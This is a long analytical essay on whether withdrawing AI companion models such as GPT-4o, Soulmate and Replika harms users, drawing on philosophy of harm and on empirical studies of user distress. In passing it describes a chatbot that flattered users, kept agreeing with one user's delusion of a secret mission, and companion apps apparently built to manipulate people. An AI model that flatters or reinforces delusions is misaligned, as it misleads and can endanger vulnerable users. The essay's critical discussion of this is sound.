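The exact numbers are uncertain. In the earlier analysis of the same Replika event, about 25% of posts were negative before the change, compared with 13% in the later version. Both versions have 38% afterwards, so the rise is about twice as large in the later one. The new classifier probably explains much of the difference, though the periods also differ slightly. For ChatGPT, paying users could select GPT-4o again on most of the 30 days after the launch, which may have softened the reaction.

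De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that he expects the average person to react similarly but less strongly. He suspects the reactions come from both who the users are, for instance people with fewer friends offline, and how companies design the apps.

### When the whole app closes

In September 2023, the companion app Soulmate announced that it was closing, with no successor for users to compare it to. Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Some described it as the deletion of a program or a departure, but most described it as a death, literal or metaphorical. According to Syracuse University iSchool, a few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

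Most of the users in Banks's study coped by saving what they could of the companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, often planning this with the companion. For *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?*, Dawson (2023) interviewed a Finnish IT specialist who told his chatbot Samantha that new rulers were shutting down her world and he had to rescue her. Futurism describes a man who wrote down his companion's answers to a set of questions and used them to build an imitation in another app. A woman in the same article asked her companion, Allur, whether she should copy him. He told her not to, and she held a farewell ritual the day before the closure.

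These users seem to have thought of a companion as something they could carry from one model to another, unlike the ChatGPT user who wrote that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. They may have been unusually willing to move, since many had come to Soulmate after Replika's change and knew from experience that an app could disappoint them. They also chose the move and carried it out themselves, which Ru's theory suggests should make it easier to see the result as the same companion. ChatGPT subscribers in August 2025 had no say in the change and no time to prepare. However, Banks collected the Soulmate users' answers in the days around the shutdown, so they can't show whether the copies still felt like the original a few months later.

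When a service closes for good, users also lose the hope of getting the old version back, which sustained the campaigns over Replika and GPT-4o. When the companion platform Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, users filled Reddit with distressed messages about the characters they might lose, according to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*.

### Were the newer models less empathetic?

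Users who mourned GPT-4o often called its successors cold. If they were right, the simplest explanation for their grief is that OpenAI replaced a warm model with a worse one, and there is less need for a theory of identity. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure this by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from the generation between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5-mini, a small GPT-5 model. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, such as one with a lonely retiree and one with a teenager who self-harms. Each had ten fixed user messages, and each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total.

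An automated tool built on a language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Three of the results are relevant here:

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: acknowledging and validating feelings | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection: responding to signs of danger | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety: avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical matters to professionals | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

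The differences in empathy are tiny and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), though in the mental-health conversations alone, the newer models did significantly better, by about a tenth of a point. The differences in crisis response and advice are clearer. GPT-5-mini responded more reliably to signs of crisis, particularly early in the conversation with the self-harming teenager, where GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 and GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. GPT-4o was more careful about advice. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy.

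The test can't support a claim that strong. The researchers did not test the full GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and they don't specify which snapshot of GPT-4o they used. If it was one of the dated snapshots, it was not the version people had been talking to through most of 2025. They also told every model to "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which could easily hide a difference in how warm the models are by default. Most replies scored near the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish good replies from very good ones. No human experts checked the scores, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool. The result is still useful evidence against the strong claim that newer models can't respond to feelings, but it is weak evidence on whether GPT-5 felt the same to talk to.

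Keeman and Keeman argue that the mismatch arose because GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes produced unusually deep replies, and people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average ones. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 compared with 0.63), but o4-mini's varied more than either, and few people mourned o4-mini. The researchers attribute this to ordinary ChatGPT users rarely talking to it. The scores also come from 14 very different scripted conversations, so part of the variation may come from differences between the scripts.

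A simpler explanation is that an empathy score does not measure how warm a reply feels. A reply can acknowledge someone's distress, validate it and suggest sensible help, and still sound impersonal. Rocha's Replika users cared about slang, playfulness and particular turns of phrase, which the empathy score was not designed to measure. OpenAI accepted that users preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and Harvard Gazette describes GPT-5 as reportedly colder and less flattering. Better crisis detection could add to the impression of coldness, because someone used to telling a companion dark thoughts at night might experience a quick and correct referral to a helpline much as Replika's users experienced "let's change the subject".

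The scripted users in the test also had no history with the model, whereas the people who complained were comparing a new model with one they had known for months. They weren't a random sample of users either. People bond with a chatbot whose manner happens to suit them. A successor that is equally good on average will suit some people better and others worse, and it is more likely to suit people worse if they had bonded with the old model. They could be right that the new model was colder to them even if an average over all users showed no difference.

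It is unclear how much of the coldness is in the replies and how much comes from knowing the old model has gone. Some users noticed the routing of September 2025 before OpenAI confirmed it, which suggests that at least part of the difference is in the replies. But OpenAI had already announced its plans, so those users may have been watching for a switch. A better test would be to have users attached to the old model rate unlabelled replies from both models in their own ongoing conversations.

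## When losing a model counts as being harmed

People can miss something badly without anyone having harmed them. Viewers mourn a cancelled television series, and few would say that the broadcaster harmed them. The argument that withdrawing a chatbot model can be different has four steps:

1. The user had something good.
2. The withdrawal took it away.
3. The user is now worse off than on the relevant baseline, the situation with which their condition should be compared.
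4. The provider is responsible for this.

Critics can dispute every step of the argument, and it may hold for some users but not others. Three imaginary subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 illustrate how users can differ. Mia, who thought of the model as a companion, grieves for a month and then recovers. Omar, who has a history of depression, stayed well while he talked to the model every evening, and relapses after it goes. Leo had come to believe that he was on a secret mission, and the model kept agreeing. He is distraught when it disappears, but the belief fades over the next few weeks.

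### Attachment to a flattering product

The main objection to step 1 is that losing an attachment may not harm users if the company's product created it. GPT-4o could be so agreeable that OpenAI reversed one of its updates, and people tend to like whoever flatters them. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) mentions concerns about companion apps designed to manipulate their users.

A similar problem arises with what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrates them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A more serious case is a girl who says she doesn't want schooling because nobody around her has ever offered it to girls. Giving her what she says she wants may do her little good. Similarly, a lonely person might prefer a chatbot to people mainly because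 people have let them down.

If a user prefers a chatbot only because they have adapted to a lack of better options, that doesn't show the chatbot was worthless to them. A prisoner who comes to love the only book in his cell has adapted to his circumstances, but his life still gets worse if a guard takes the book. An adaptive preference is a reason to give someone better options, which removing the one they have doesn't do by itself.

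Flattery can also mislead users about their relationship with a model. A reasonable test is whether the user would still value the bond after learning how the product encouraged it. Mia might pass, since she could know that the model flattered her and still enjoy its jokes. Leo would fail, because he valued the model's confirmation of a mission that didn't exist. Many users would probably fall in between. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that losing a companion can amount to discovering a deception, when users learn that a company's decisions shaped a relationship that seemed genuine. But these users may still be right that the conversations helped them through some bad nights.

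Losing something worthless can also hurt. Suppose a doctor has kept a patient on a sedative for years without good reason, and stopping it causes weeks of anxiety and insomnia. The patient's symptoms are real even though she should never have taken the drug. They are a good reason to taper the drug (stop it in stages), but they don't show that she should take it for ever. Leo's distress likewise counts as suffering even if he lost nothing worth having, so an argument based on distress alone doesn't depend on step 1.

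The objection is also awkward for a provider to make, because if its product manufactured the attachment, the provider helped create the need that the withdrawal leaves unmet. That weakens step 1 but strengthens step 4.

### What the withdrawal took away

OpenAI could object to step 2 that it took very little from users. Subscribers kept their conversations, the voices and access to newer models. This is a good answer for some users, such as a copywriter who learned to work with the new model in two weeks and lost some time and convenience, but not their livelihood.

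This is a weaker answer to Mia, who feels that her companion is gone. She could be wrong, and there may be no fact about whether GPT-5 is the same companion as GPT-4o. She may therefore have lost less than she thinks and still be suffering as much as she says, just as someone who mistakenly believes a friend has died still sincerely grieves.

If the successor keeps Omar well in the evenings, he hasn't lost the support he depended on, even if he likes the new model less. But if he can't bring himself to talk to it, it doesn't replace what he had, though its replies might score just as well in a test.

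### Accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about the comparison in step 3. There are three main accounts:

- On the counterfactual account, people suffer a harm if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a formal version for events. An event is harmful overall for someone if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen, meaning the situation most like the real one apart from that event.
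- On the temporal account, people suffer a harm if they are worse off than they were before.
- On the non-comparative account, people suffer a harm if they are in a bad state, whatever came before and whatever else might have happened. According to Rabenberg, in *Harm*, an article with the same short title, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin defends a version in which a bad state is one that clashes severely with the person's will.

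*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) gives counterexamples to all three accounts. Suppose Batman plans to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them himself and decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the counterfactual account implies that he is harmed, when he has only missed a benefit. The same account would count anyone who joined ChatGPT in March 2026 and would have enjoyed GPT-4o as harmed. It can also miss real harms. If Al breaks Tim's nose when someone else was certain to break it anyway, the account implies that Al did not harm Tim, because Tim is no worse off than he would have been.

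The temporal account can't explain why a person born with a painful condition is harmed, since they have never been better off. The case of a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points is a problem for the non-comparative account, because she seems to have been harmed but isn't in a bad state.

Unruh's solution combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts. On her view, people suffer a harm if their life contains ill-being, such as pain, or if their well-being is lower than before. She treats who did the harming as a separate question. If Anne's nose is broken, she is in a harmed state whether or not Bert could have made a difference to it. Unruh thinks the counterfactual account seems attractive mainly because it helps answer whether Bert did the harming.

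The table applies the three accounts to the imaginary subscribers, using the moment before the removal as the temporal baseline.

| User | Counterfactual, compared with GPT-4o staying | Temporal | Non-comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, who grieves for a month | Harm during that month; the overall result depends on how she would have fared with the model later | Harm until she recovers | Harm, if a month of grief is bad enough in itself |
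| Omar, who relapses | Serious harm, unless he would have relapsed anyway | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Leo, whose delusions fade | Distress at first, but a benefit overall | Worse at first in how he feels, better later | Harm while he is ill or distressed, whatever the cause |

Leo's case depends on the difference between harm in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, and harm overall. In Unruh's example, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She is better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. Leo's distress is a harm in the same sense, even though the change is good for him overall.

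The good outcome for Leo is an assumption, though. He might conclude that OpenAI silenced the model to stop his mission and believe in the mission even more firmly, or the successor's replies might support his belief. None of the accounts can show in advance that ending access will help someone with delusions, and none settles what it means for someone's life to go well. If only feelings mattered, Leo would clearly be worse off during the first week, but someone who thinks contact with reality matters in itself might say he had already begun to benefit.

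### Choosing the baseline

Omar is harmed on all three accounts, but a provider could avoid that result under the temporal account by comparing his condition with an earlier time. If Omar was depressed before he first used ChatGPT, his relapse has only returned him to where he started. The temporal account doesn't specify which earlier time to use. Unruh herself uses an earlier time in reply to an objection about a patient whose doctor delays his recovery. The patient is no worse off than yesterday, but he is worse off than before he fell ill.

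Omar's loss is better measured from just before the withdrawal than from before the service existed. The earlier baseline would imply that nobody can be made worse off by losing something good if the person who took it away had also provided it, yet Omar had a period of good health and no longer has it.

The counterfactual account also requires choosing an alternative to compare the decision with. If OpenAI would have retired GPT-4o by the summer anyway, then compared with that outcome, the February decision moved Mia's grief forward by a few months and may have caused no extra grief. The decision may have caused much more grief compared with a world in which OpenAI kept the model for ten years.

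*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses a different baseline, in which the companion has an adequate plan for its closure and users understand that it might close. The harm is then the part of the distress that better preparation would have prevented. That part could be substantial. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

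The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to retire a model should compare retiring it with keeping it for a realistic period, because the difference between the two is the effect of its decision. A company deciding how to retire the model should compare an abrupt retirement with a better-prepared one. Someone deciding who needs help afterwards can ignore both comparisons, since Omar needs help even if he would have relapsed anyway.

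### Ceasing to help or doing harm

Even if Omar is worse off, OpenAI might say that it did not harm him and only stopped helping him. Many people think this difference matters because they believe doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Switching off a model is an action, but some actions seem only to end help.

McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) offers the best-known account of when withdrawing aid counts as doing harm rather than allowing it. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, describes a pair of McMahan's cases in which a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter has placed a net below. The person's enemy does harm if he takes the net away, but the firefighter only allows harm if he moves it to catch two other people.

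According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan holds that people who remove a protection merely allow harm if they provided it themselves and it either still needs something more from them or isn't working yet. Otherwise, they do harm.

By this rule, OpenAI allowed Omar's relapse, because it had provided GPT-4o and every reply used the company's computers. If Omar had been running a copy of the model on his own laptop and OpenAI had deleted it remotely, that would count as doing harm, because the copy would no longer have needed anything from the company. The petition for the model's weights was in effect a request to make GPT-4o independent of OpenAI in this way.

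In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) object that McMahan's account is circular. McMahan treats aid as still dependent on its provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when the provider needs to do nothing more. But deciding what properly belongs to someone requires knowing what they may rightly keep for themselves. McMahan would then be classifying some withdrawals as "letting die" because they are permissible. If they are right, OpenAI can't show that it acted permissibly by pointing out that it only stopped helping, because that description already assumes that subscribers had no claim to the model.

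The case is more complicated if the provider helped create the need. In 1993, McMahan held that withdrawing aid counts as letting die only if the person withdrawing it did not cause the other person's need for it. Persson and Savulescu explain that elsewhere he holds that withdrawal can be letting die even if that person did cause the need, but that it may turn the earlier act into a killing. On this view, someone who infects a patient, supports him for a while and then disconnects him has killed him by infecting him. This suggests judging a provider on the whole history of the product, including how it encouraged people to depend on it.

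Persson and Savulescu describe a case called Shock that shows how Omar's case differs from Mia's. A machine gives a dying patient a drug that might prolong his life, but his body adapts to it so much that stopping it will kill him by shock. His carers then learn that his disease will kill him at the same moment anyway. If they switch off the machine, they cause his death, because withdrawing the drug creates a new cause of death. But forbidding them to do it would be unreasonable, since he is no worse off.

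Omar's relapse is like the return of the underlying disease, because OpenAI didn't cause his depression and GPT-4o had been holding it back. Mia's grief is more like the shock, because it could not have occurred without a bond that OpenAI's product helped form. OpenAI is therefore more clearly the cause of Mia's grief than of Omar's relapse, even though the relapse is much worse.

People also seem to owe more to those they have put at risk than to strangers they could help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which someone has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the victim or save five other people from drowning. Hanna concludes that they must warn the victim. OpenAI argued that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use. By the same reasoning, if its product made some people dependent, helping a larger number of others might not cancel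 what it owed them. But the analogy is loose, since releasing a chatbot that many people enjoy is very different from poisoning a teapot.

Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because the companies have some control over chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. They concede that companies can't perfectly control what a chatbot writes. A company has much more control over withdrawing a model, since it chooses when to do it, how much notice to give and what replaces it.

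Calling a withdrawal "ceasing to help" isn't enough to excuse it. Woollard notes that many people would call it murder if the owner of the net removed it just to protect its expensive frame from the heat, even though he was withdrawing his own aid. McMahan himself found it hard to believe that how a person is involved in an outcome could matter more than the outcome. The gravity of the harm and the burden of preventing it matter a great deal, however the withdrawal is classified.

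### Promises, reliance and Second Sight

Persson and Savulescu think it absurd that withdrawing aid could be wrong if never supplying it would have been permissible. Reliance is a good reason to doubt their view. Omar might have stopped looking for other support because GPT-4o was helping him. If OpenAI had never offered the model, he would not have made that choice.

Reliance creates a stronger claim when the provider has encouraged it. In the law on public authorities, a person has a "legitimate expectation" when a promise or settled practice gives them good reason to expect something. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", so the #keep4o movement can reasonably complain that 15 days was too little, especially as developers got 91 days. But that promise did not commit him to keeping the model. Users would also find it hard to base an expectation on settled practice, because, as *Harmful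 Traits of AI Companions* observes, there are few norms about what companies owe users when they close a companion service.

The American company Second Sight is a useful test case because its users depended on a device implanted in their bodies. The device, a retinal implant called the Argus II, gave some blind people crude vision. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, more than 350 people had received one when the company began to phase it out in 2019 and then nearly collapsed financially. Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports that the company stopped offering upgrades in March 2020, when it announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, but that its website still offered "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades".

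Science Friday recounts how Barbara Campbell was changing trains in a New York subway station when her implant beeped and shut down. She lost the patches of light and dark that it had let her see for four years. Such a loss could be permanent for patients whose implants broke after the company stopped repairing them. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) quotes a warning from the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a dead implant could also cause medical complications, interfere with MRI scans and be painful or expensive to remove.

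By McMahan's rule, Second Sight stopped helping its patients, since it didn't remove working implants from their eyes. This is arguably clearer than in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI removed a model that still worked. Even so, the patients' complaint seems stronger than that of most GPT-4o users. They had accepted surgery for a device whose maker offered future upgrades, and they could not undo that choice. If an implant failed, they might be worse off in some ways than before the operation, because they were blind again and had a device in their eyes that no longer worked. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. At the least, Second Sight should have arranged for someone to keep repairing the implants, if it could afford to.

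ChatGPT's users could leave more easily than Second Sight's because they had rival models to choose from. OpenAI had also sold them a subscription to a changing service. But OpenAI was not close to collapse, so it could more easily have kept its old product going. A company that marketed a chatbot as a lifelong companion, or as part of a treatment, would come closer to Second Sight's position. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites the social robot Moxie as a broadly similar case, in which the provider encouraged attachment, did not prepare users for the end and caused considerable distress.

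### The claim of dispossession

Some critics go further and claim that users lose something that was rightfully theirs. Luo's preprint *Deprecation as dispossession* (2026), which Wu cites, describes the loss this way in its title and refers to an "emerging civil rights gap" in its subtitle. This view would change the analysis of OpenAI's responsibility, because if GPT-4o belonged to its users in some sense, then OpenAI took something from them instead of withdrawing its own aid.

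The complaint has an obvious weakness, since subscribers never owned the model. They paid for access to a service, which doesn't normally confer ownership. Civil rights are also an odd basis for the complaint, because they typically protect people from discrimination or abuse of power by the state, while OpenAI removed GPT-4o for every ordinary subscriber. Disabled users, for example, might have a better case if they depended on the model in ways that its successor could not match, but that would be an argument about accessibility. A general right to keep a model would also oblige companies to run every model that anyone had come to rely on.

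A narrower claim, about the work users put in, is more plausible. Users wrote their half of the conversations, and many spent months creating characters and instructions. A company that deleted this work without warning would be taking something users had made. OpenAI left the conversations in place, so this claim would not apply to most of what GPT-4o's users lost.

People can also object to OpenAI's power over them without claiming to own anything. Lange (2026) argues that a central ethical problem with relational AI is who holds power over the interaction. When trust breaks down, users can't reconcile with the party responsible, because they have been talking to the chatbot and it was the company that acted. Lange proposes "continuity assurance" as one external safeguard. The argument about power fits the complaint of users who wanted to choose whom they talked to. It would justify limits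 on how a company ends a relationship more easily than it would justify a right to have the relationship continue.

### Harms that a company may be right to cause

The four-step argument looks strong for someone like Omar if no adequate substitute was available and the company had encouraged him to rely on the model. Even then, it wouldn't follow that the company should have kept the model, which might also have been feeding Leo's delusions or been very expensive to run for a few people. A doctor can be right to stop a dangerous drug even though some patients will suffer withdrawal symptoms. Establishing that people were harmed also doesn't settle whether many small harms outweigh a few grave ones.

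A good reason for withdrawing a model doesn't cancel the harm to Omar, either. A provider that shows a model was dangerous has justified withdrawing it, but may still not have done enough for the people harmed by the withdrawal. Unruh notes that losses of welfare generally support claims to compensation, while missed benefits don't. Omar might not be owed money, but he has a better claim to advance notice and help than someone who never used GPT-4o but would have liked to try it.

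A company can also wrong people without harming them. If OpenAI broke its promise of plenty of notice, it wronged every subscriber who had relied on that promise, including those who tried the new model on the first day and liked it better.

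## What the evidence shows about mental health after a withdrawal

Of the three imaginary subscribers, Omar suffers the most serious harm, because his depression returns when he loses GPT-4o. Users' posts about their despair are not enough to establish whether many real users are like him.

### What a convincing study would need

If someone was well in January 2026 and depressed in March, the retirement of GPT-4o in February could be the reason, but so could a lost job, a change of medication or the normal course of depression, which comes and goes. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after the withdrawal with an established questionnaire, and compare them with similar people who kept the model, since some of those people would relapse too. They would also have to keep measuring for months, because a bad week and a lasting depression can look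 the same at first.

The study would have to be large as well. Suppose 10% of vulnerable users would relapse in a given period anyway, and losing the model raises this to 12%. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The company that runs a model is best placed to compare users who lose it with users who keep it. It could retire the model for a random half of its users a few months before the rest, and ask both groups the same questions. OpenAI came close to creating a comparison group by accident when it let organisations keep GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for seven weeks after other subscribers lost it, but business customers are a poor match for people who used the model for personal conversation.

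In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of roughly this design, though with a much milder loss. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03, where β is the estimated effect on the loneliness score). The difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02). The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given AI.

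This is evidence against losing access to a chatbot being bad for the typical user, but it is much weaker evidence about Omar or Mia. The participants had volunteered for a short break, after which they could have the same assistant back, and 84.4% of them used AI most often for productivity.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

*Disrupted Companionship* studied real losses on a much larger scale. It searched for news about 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, and separately for companion services that had closed. It found 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended something that existing users had relied on for companionship. Sixteen of the 19 platforms involved were dedicated companion systems, including three mental-health chatbots and a robot. The others were ChatGPT, Meta AI and Pi, a general assistant from Inflection.

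The researchers sorted the events into six types:

| What the company did | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate closed; OpenAI removed GPT-4o |
| Limited how much users could interact or keep | 7 | Chai hid chat history older than 14 days |
| Limited what users could talk about | 5 | ChatGPT routed sensitive conversations to other models |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduced a model that users found repetitive |
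| Removed one way of reaching the service | 2 | SpicyChat lost its iPhone app |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

Only the first type is a withdrawal, and most of the others are forms of functional degradation, so an average over all the events is not an estimate of the effect of a withdrawal. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the events.

Two of the researchers independently rated each event as high or low on four dimensions of risk:

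- *Relational discontinuity* is high if the change removes or substantially restricts something that supported the relationship (22 of the 30 events).
- *Population vulnerability* is high if the change directly affects a group known to be vulnerable, such as children or users of a mental-health chatbot (9 events).
- *Communication deficit* is high if the company did not adequately explain beforehand what would change, for whom and when (20 events).
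- *Transition-support deficit* is high if the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version, refunds or mental-health resources (22 events).

The raters agreed well, with kappa between 0.73 and 0.83. They ignored how users reacted, so that a company could rate a change before making it. Relational discontinuity therefore differs from identity discontinuity, which is a user's perception. For example, the raters gave a low score to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, because users still had the same model, and a high score to the model's later removal.

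### Measuring distress on Reddit

Nineteen of the 30 events had a clear start date and enough Reddit activity to analyse. For these, the researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. They used automated classifiers to label each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness, and a word list to score the language of grief for valence (how positive it is) and activation (how emotionally intense it is).

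The researchers then fitted an interrupted time-series model, which projects the earlier trend forward and estimates how far the later data depart from it. In simplified form, the expected level of a given sign on day $t$ is

$$\eta_t = \alpha + \beta t + \lambda x_t + \theta D_t + \psi D_t t$$

Day 0 is the start of the disruption. The first two terms are the usual level and the existing trend. The term $x_t$ is the level of the same sign that day in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, included so that a week of bleak news isn't counted as an effect of the disruption. $D_t$ is 0 before the disruption and 1 from then on, so $\theta$ and $\psi$ have no effect before it.

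$\theta$ is the immediate jump, and $\psi$ is the change in the daily trend afterward. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 posts on a forum usually show stress, and that the number rises to 14 on the day of a shutdown. If it then falls by one every two days, the forum is back to normal after eight days. If it stays at 14, the distress lasts much longer, even though $\theta$ is the same.

The model is also hierarchical and Bayesian. It estimates all 19 events together and uses what similar events have in common to make each estimate more stable. The main results describe an event with average ratings on the four dimensions, so none of them is an estimate for GPT-4o specifically.

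### The jump and what followed

Four signs of distress rose when a disruption began. The researchers report most results as log-odds, which the table converts to percentages.

| Sign | Immediate change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Grief activation | up 0.23 standard deviations | about −0.13 to 0.58 |

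These changes are modest. If 1% of posts had shown suicidal thoughts before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would take the share to about 1.1%. The intervals for suicidal expression and grief activation also include zero. The researchers still count both as increases because they selected results by a rule under which they expect no more than 5% of the selected results to have the wrong sign. This suggests that suicidal expression probably rose, but it is weak evidence for any particular amount. Neither depression nor loneliness showed an average jump that met the same standard.

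Stress was the only sign whose average change in slope met the criterion. The odds of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, with an interval from a fall of 1.0% to a rise of 0.2%. At the central estimate, the jump in stress would take about 15 days to disappear, one day longer than the study period. The study doesn't establish whether the average rises in anxiety, suicidal expression and grief activation faded within two weeks.

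The differences between events were larger than the average effects. The next table compares the immediate jump for events rated high on each dimension with the jump for events rated low, holding the other dimensions constant.

| High rating on | Sign | Extra rise in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Suicidal expression | 45.6% | 10.2% to 90.9% |
| Relational discontinuity | Loneliness | 35.2% | 2.7% to 77.4% |
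| Relational discontinuity | Stress | 12.3% | −1.3% to 28.0% |
| Relational discontinuity | Depression | 9.7% | −0.6% to 20.5% |
| Transition-support deficit | Loneliness | 49.2% | 7.2% to 108.0% |
| Transition-support deficit | Depression | 7.7% | −3.2% to 19.2% |

The results for grief are harder to interpret, and the intervals for all of the estimates include zero. The language of grief was more intense but also more positive where relational discontinuity was high, perhaps because people were posting affectionate farewells. It was more negative where companies gave no transition support.

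Some of the extra distress seems to have faded quickly. After events without transition support, the odds of loneliness fell by 3.8% a day relative to other events, a rate at which the extra loneliness would disappear in about ten days. The extra depression after events with high relational discontinuity would disappear in about a week. But the researchers found no comparable decline in the extra suicidal expression, which is the most worrying result in the study. Poor communication was not associated with a larger initial jump, but the odds of depression afterwards rose by 1.4% a day relative to well-explained events, with an interval that just includes zero.

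These comparisons depend on very few events. Only eight of the original 30 were rated low for relational discontinuity, and only eight for transition-support deficit, so each low group contains at most eight of the 19 events in the model. One or two unusual communities could account for much of a difference. Companies that help people leave may also have users who were less attached to begin with. Transition support plausibly reduces loneliness, but this study isn't good evidence that it would reduce it by a third or a half.

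The choice of events probably exaggerates the average effect, because the researchers included an event only if users had completely lost access to something or there was evidence of a negative reaction. Using a single start date could understate the effect, because when a company announces a closure in advance, some of the distress may come before day 0 and count as normal.

A classifier can also mistake the subject of a post for a symptom. In earlier tests, these classifiers were about 90% accurate. If one post in 100 were truly suicidal and the classifier were right 90% of the time about both suicidal and other posts, 11 out of every 12 posts it flagged would be false alarms. This might not matter if the rate of false alarms stayed constant, but after a shutdown, users write about deletion, death and saying goodbye. A classifier trained on posts from a suicide forum could easily misread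 a post about a companion's death as suicidal. Such errors may explain some of the rise in suicidal expression.

### Fourteen studies, and one clear shutdown

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviews published research on people who depended on a companion chatbot or grieved when it changed. The researchers searched four databases in July 2026, screened 977 unique records and included 14 studies, none of which is about the removal of GPT-4o.

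The reviewers rated 13 of the studies as high quality and one as medium, using a tool that checks whether researchers did their chosen kind of study well. A careful set of interviews can therefore score highly even though interviews can't establish that a shutdown caused anyone's depression. The tool has no official cut-off for "high", so the reviewers set their own at four of five criteria.

In their summary table, the reviewers list 11 of the 14 studies under "actual disruption", but they use the term loosely. One of the 11 is about Replika chatbots that sexually harassed users, and another links sadness to everyday technical failures. A third is a survey of 7,027 people in four countries, in which, according to the table, 35% missed their chatbot after several days. In the text, the reviewers cite only eight studies as evidence about real interruptions. Only one, Banks's study of 58 Soulmate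 users, clearly followed a complete shutdown.

Another of the 14, from Norway, comes closer to measuring the same people before and after a change. The researchers interviewed 25 Replika users over time, and the reviewers report that updates could leave people feeling they were talking to a "stranger". But the interviews were open-ended and didn't use a clinical scale.

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues conclude that losing or changing a companion "may be linked" to effects that resemble a breakup or a grief that other people don't recognise. They make no causal claim, and they note that the reports of anxiety and withdrawal symptoms come largely from users' online posts, not clinical diagnoses. They may also have missed relevant work, because they included only open-access articles and didn't search for terms like "shutdown" and "model update".

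### What GPT-4o's users expected

In February 2026, the Guardian reported a survey in which 64% of respondents expected the loss of GPT-4o to have a significant or severe effect on their overall mental health. LiFO's *Η OpenAI απέσυρε το πιο «γοητευτικό της chatbot» απογοητεύοντας χιλιάδες χρήστες*, a Greek summary of the article, adds that 95% of respondents used the model for companionship. The summary does not say how many people responded or how they were recruited.

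The survey's origin is uncertain. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* mentions Ursie Hart, who used an AI companion while struggling with ADHD and gathered testimonies from hundreds of other users. The 64% figure may come from her work, but the article doesn't include it.

Even without those details, the 95% is a sign that the respondents were unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The 64% therefore applies to people who were already attached to the model, and would greatly overstate the expectations of ChatGPT users in general.

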